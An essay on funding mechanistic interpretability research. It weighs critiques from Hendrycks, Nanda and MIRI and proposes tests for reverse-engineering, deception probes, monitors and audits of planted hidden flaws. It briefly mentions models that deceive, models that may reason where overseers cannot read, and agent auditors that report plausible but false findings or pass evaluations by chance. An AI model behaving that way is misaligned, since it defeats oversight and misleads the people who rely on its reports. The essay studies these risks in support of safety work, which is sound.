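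Goodfire argued that neural networks contain more order than their size suggests. Its researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Other researchers found that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much like adding hours on a clock. Goodfire also argued that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because researchers can record every value and repeat any experiment.

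In a LessWrong discussion of interpretability, a commenter with experience in neuroscience disputed the last point. The commenter thought neuroscience faced deeper obstacles than difficult measurements, although many people in interpretability seem to assume that easier measurements would solve it. They also thought interpretability had more to learn from neuroscience's failures than from its successes. Korznikov's tests of SAEs showed that perfect recordings of activity don't establish which description of it is right. Goodfire's examples show that some networks contain readable structure, but the researchers knew what to look for because species' ancestry and the addition of numbers were already understood.

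### The case for less

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott called for cuts to funding for mechanistic interpretability. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking each molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough to keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, a billionth as much. They argue that if so short a description were accurate, the model could have been far smaller, and that whatever the description leaves out will include the unusual cases where models are most dangerous.

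They also argue from the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, but its explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should scale the work down and plan as if it will fail.

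The record is a good reason to distrust early excitement. The argument from size is weaker, because nobody has to hold a whole explanation in mind at once. A programmer can trace a fault through an operating system without remembering its millions of lines of code. Operating systems are easier in one respect, because people deliberately divided them into parts, while researchers still disagree about how far neural networks divide into parts at all. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend an alternative, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Since this method also reads a model's internal activity, their argument applies to reverse-engineering but not to probes.

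Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has become less optimistic about the field, but funders can't easily cite him in favor of cuts because he still wants the work funded as one imperfect safeguard among several. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) gave up his earlier belief that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, and Wiblin reports that he considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The hardest problem he sees is showing that a model is not deceptive. An investigator who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

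One commenter replied that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another pointed out that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they describe. Nanda doubted that even the 99.9% would be safe, since many pieces that make sense individually may combine in ways nobody expects.

A better objection concerns the alternatives to interpretability. Nanda thought reading a model's written reasoning was probably an easier way to improve safety. A commenter answered that the most dangerous models might reason where nobody could read it. By December 2026, Lindsey had reported movement in that direction at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If black-box checks get worse, interpretability becomes more valuable even if it hasn't improved.

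### When MIRI closed its own programs

Alignment researchers have abandoned programs before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began several new lines of technical research in 2017 and kept most of the results private. In December 2020 it announced that progress had been slow. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the effort had largely failed, meaning that he and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

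MIRI's decision was honest, and hard for people who had spent three years on the research, but it was almost useless as evidence for anyone else. MIRI reported its leaders' judgment of their own progress, but did not identify a test the work had failed or give enough detail to show whether the ideas or their execution were at fault. An outside funder could reasonably stop paying for MIRI's version, but could not tell whether to support a similar project elsewhere.

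In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and later that year it parted with its agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of idealized decision-makers. MIRI made these changes because it thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built dangerously capable AI, and that governments might be able to delay such AI. This reasoning wasn't evidence against the mathematics, and it would justify closing nearly any slow program. It depends on a forecast of AI progress and on the belief that MIRI could do more good through policy, so a funder who doubts either has no reason to copy the decision.

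Google DeepMind's decision to scale back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a better example. The team published the task, the baseline and the scores, and said what would make it reconsider.

### Four bets instead of one

"Interpretability" covers work with such different goals that a single budget for it makes little sense. A linear probe that catches deception would be no evidence that people can reverse-engineer a whole network, and a failure to reverse-engineer one would not make the probe less useful. Funders could judge four bets separately, with tests like these:

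| Bet | Baseline to beat | A reason to spend more | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse-engineering | Predictions by an AI system that has seen only the model's past behavior | Explanations predict rare failures that the baseline misses, and cover more of the model as effort grows | After two years, explanations still cover only hand-picked behaviors |
| Probes and monitors | The best monitor that reads the model's text, with equal cost and false alarms | Adding a probe catches new kinds of misbehavior that the text monitor misses | Adding probes catches nothing extra in two successive generations of models |
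| Audits of misbehavior | Auditors with the same time, chat access and training data, but no internal tools | Auditors with the tools find more hidden flaws in blind tests | Auditors without the tools do as well across many different flaws |
| Models built to be interpretable | An ordinary model of equal ability, studied with the best existing tools | The extra cost of readability stays level as the models grow | The extra cost rises steeply with size |

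For reverse-engineering, researchers have to make their predictions before the test. Given enough freedom, they can explain almost any behavior after seeing it, as Lakatos said Marxists did with the Russian revolution. The test should routinely include changing the format of the questions, since that weakened the Chinchilla explanation. The two-year limit is arbitrary, and a funder should extend it if coverage is rising steadily. Neural translation deserved money in 2015 for the same reason, because it was improving even though it was still behind.

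A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value. Suppose a text monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful actions and a probe catches 70. If their misses are unrelated, the probe catches seven of the ten that the monitor missed, and together they catch 97. If the probe catches only what the monitor has already caught, the total is still 90. Open Philanthropy therefore allowed for probes that perform worse than the baseline but improve it when the two are combined. It also chose the baseline according to the amount of labeled data. Researchers with plenty of labeled examples should compare a probe with a model trained on the same labels, and those with few should compare it with a model given only instructions.

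The two main philanthropic funders describe progress on probes differently. In 2025 Open Philanthropy knew of no probe that had proved useful for realistic oversight. A year later Schmidt Sciences called probes the best current method for detecting deceptive behavior, though it said that no detector works for every kind. Both may be right, since a method can outperform others in experiments before anyone has relied on it.

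Schmidt Sciences defines deception as a contradiction between what a model says and what it internally represents as true. This makes probes harder to check, because a powerful probe can learn to recognize falsehoods that the model doesn't represent as false. Such a probe would still help catch errors, but it wouldn't show that the model was lying. Researchers can test for this by training the same probe on a randomized copy of the model. If the probe still works, it has probably learned to recognize falsehoods without relying on what the original model represents as true.

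Audits have had encouraging results, but from few trials. Marks's experiment had only four teams. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a contest in which some teams build deceptive behavior into models and others try to find it without knowing what it is. This is the right design, but it needs many more trials than a contest between human teams usually provides. If internal tools raise the chance of finding a flaw from 50% to 75%, researchers need about 58 audits with the tools and 58 without to have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

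The last bet has the hardest commercial problem, because somebody has to want the finished model. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for such proposals, requiring them to aim for at least the level of Pythia, a family of fairly small open models, though not to match the leading models. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, has a grant from the UK institute's fund for a system whose parts exchange hypotheses and criticism in ordinary language, so that people can inspect the reasoning.

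Judging whether this approach is affordable requires training models of more than one size. Suppose a readable model costs twice as much to train as an ordinary one of equal ability. If that ratio stays at two as models grow, a hospital or a government might pay the extra. If the ratio doubles with every tenfold increase in size, a model a thousand times larger would cost 16 times as much as its ordinary equivalent, and hardly anybody would pay that. Training three or four sizes would give an early indication of whether the ratio is rising, much as a small group in 1998 could have measured how neural networks improved with more data.

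### Less time for slow programs

Research that takes years is worth less to a funder who expects advanced AI soon. If a program needs five years and the funder sees only a 25% chance of having that long, its results must be worth four times as much to justify the same funding as a program certain to finish in time. This favors probes and audits, which take less time.

The same forecasts can support slow programs, because AI capable enough to be dangerous could probably also do interpretability research. Work that would take people five years might take AI systems a few months, if somebody had already worked out good tests for it. On that view, a funder should pay now for benchmarks and for small networks with known structure, and leave most of the reverse-engineering until later. Nanda admitted that he couldn't reason well about what "thousands of years" of automated research would produce.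 That uncertainty justifies only modest spending to keep the option open.

### Cheaper trials, and more of them

AI agents already do some of this research. Goodfire uses them, and Fraser-Taliente's group used them as auditors. Running 116 audits would be far too expensive with human teams but is an ordinary experiment with agents. The audits would need to cover many different flaws, because 58 agents looking for the same flaw would mostly all succeed or all fail.

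In the earlier example of a program with a 10% chance of success, a trial that cost 5 was worth buying only if fewer than about 26% of programs that don't work passed it. If agents reduce the cost to 1, the limit rises to about 40%. Funders can therefore afford to try more ideas, including some they would have dismissed before.

Agents can also make the trials worse. An agent told to find an interpretable neuron will usually report something plausible, and one that can run an evaluation hundreds of times may find a setting that passes by chance. If this raised the pass rate for worthless programs from 20% to 45%, the trial would not be worth running even if it were free. Funders should spend some of the savings on hidden test data and on people who check surprising successes by hand. Agents help black-box research too, so an interpretability tool that beat the baseline in 2025 now has to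 beat a better one.

### What outside money adds

Companies have a reason to pay for monitors and investigations, since they need them for their own products. They can also study their most capable models directly, which most grantees can't. A philanthropic grant for a better misuse detector may therefore pay for work that Google DeepMind or Anthropic would have done anyway. Outside money would make more difference in areas the companies are leaving, which now include full reverse-engineering.

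But companies may be leaving interpretability for good reasons, and they know more about the work than any outside funder. DeepMind's disappointing progress should lower a funder's estimate of how likely the research is to succeed, even if the field has become "neglected". Anthropic's change of priorities should lower it much less, and Lindsey's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

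The value of another grant also depends on how many people are still taking networks apart. Shallow Review's estimate of 100 to 200 reflects work from 2025, before Lindsey announced the change at Anthropic. If most of them are still doing this work, another grant adds little. If only 30 are, it could add a lot, but only for projects that a small group can do well. Gao's small readable models seem to be that kind of project, while mapping a leading commercial model probably isn't.

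Independent testing is useful in either case. A company that has built an auditing tool has little incentive to pay for 58 audits without it, and customers or regulators would have reason to doubt the result if it did. Outside funders could pay to compare audits with and without the tool, but they would first have to negotiate access to the models.
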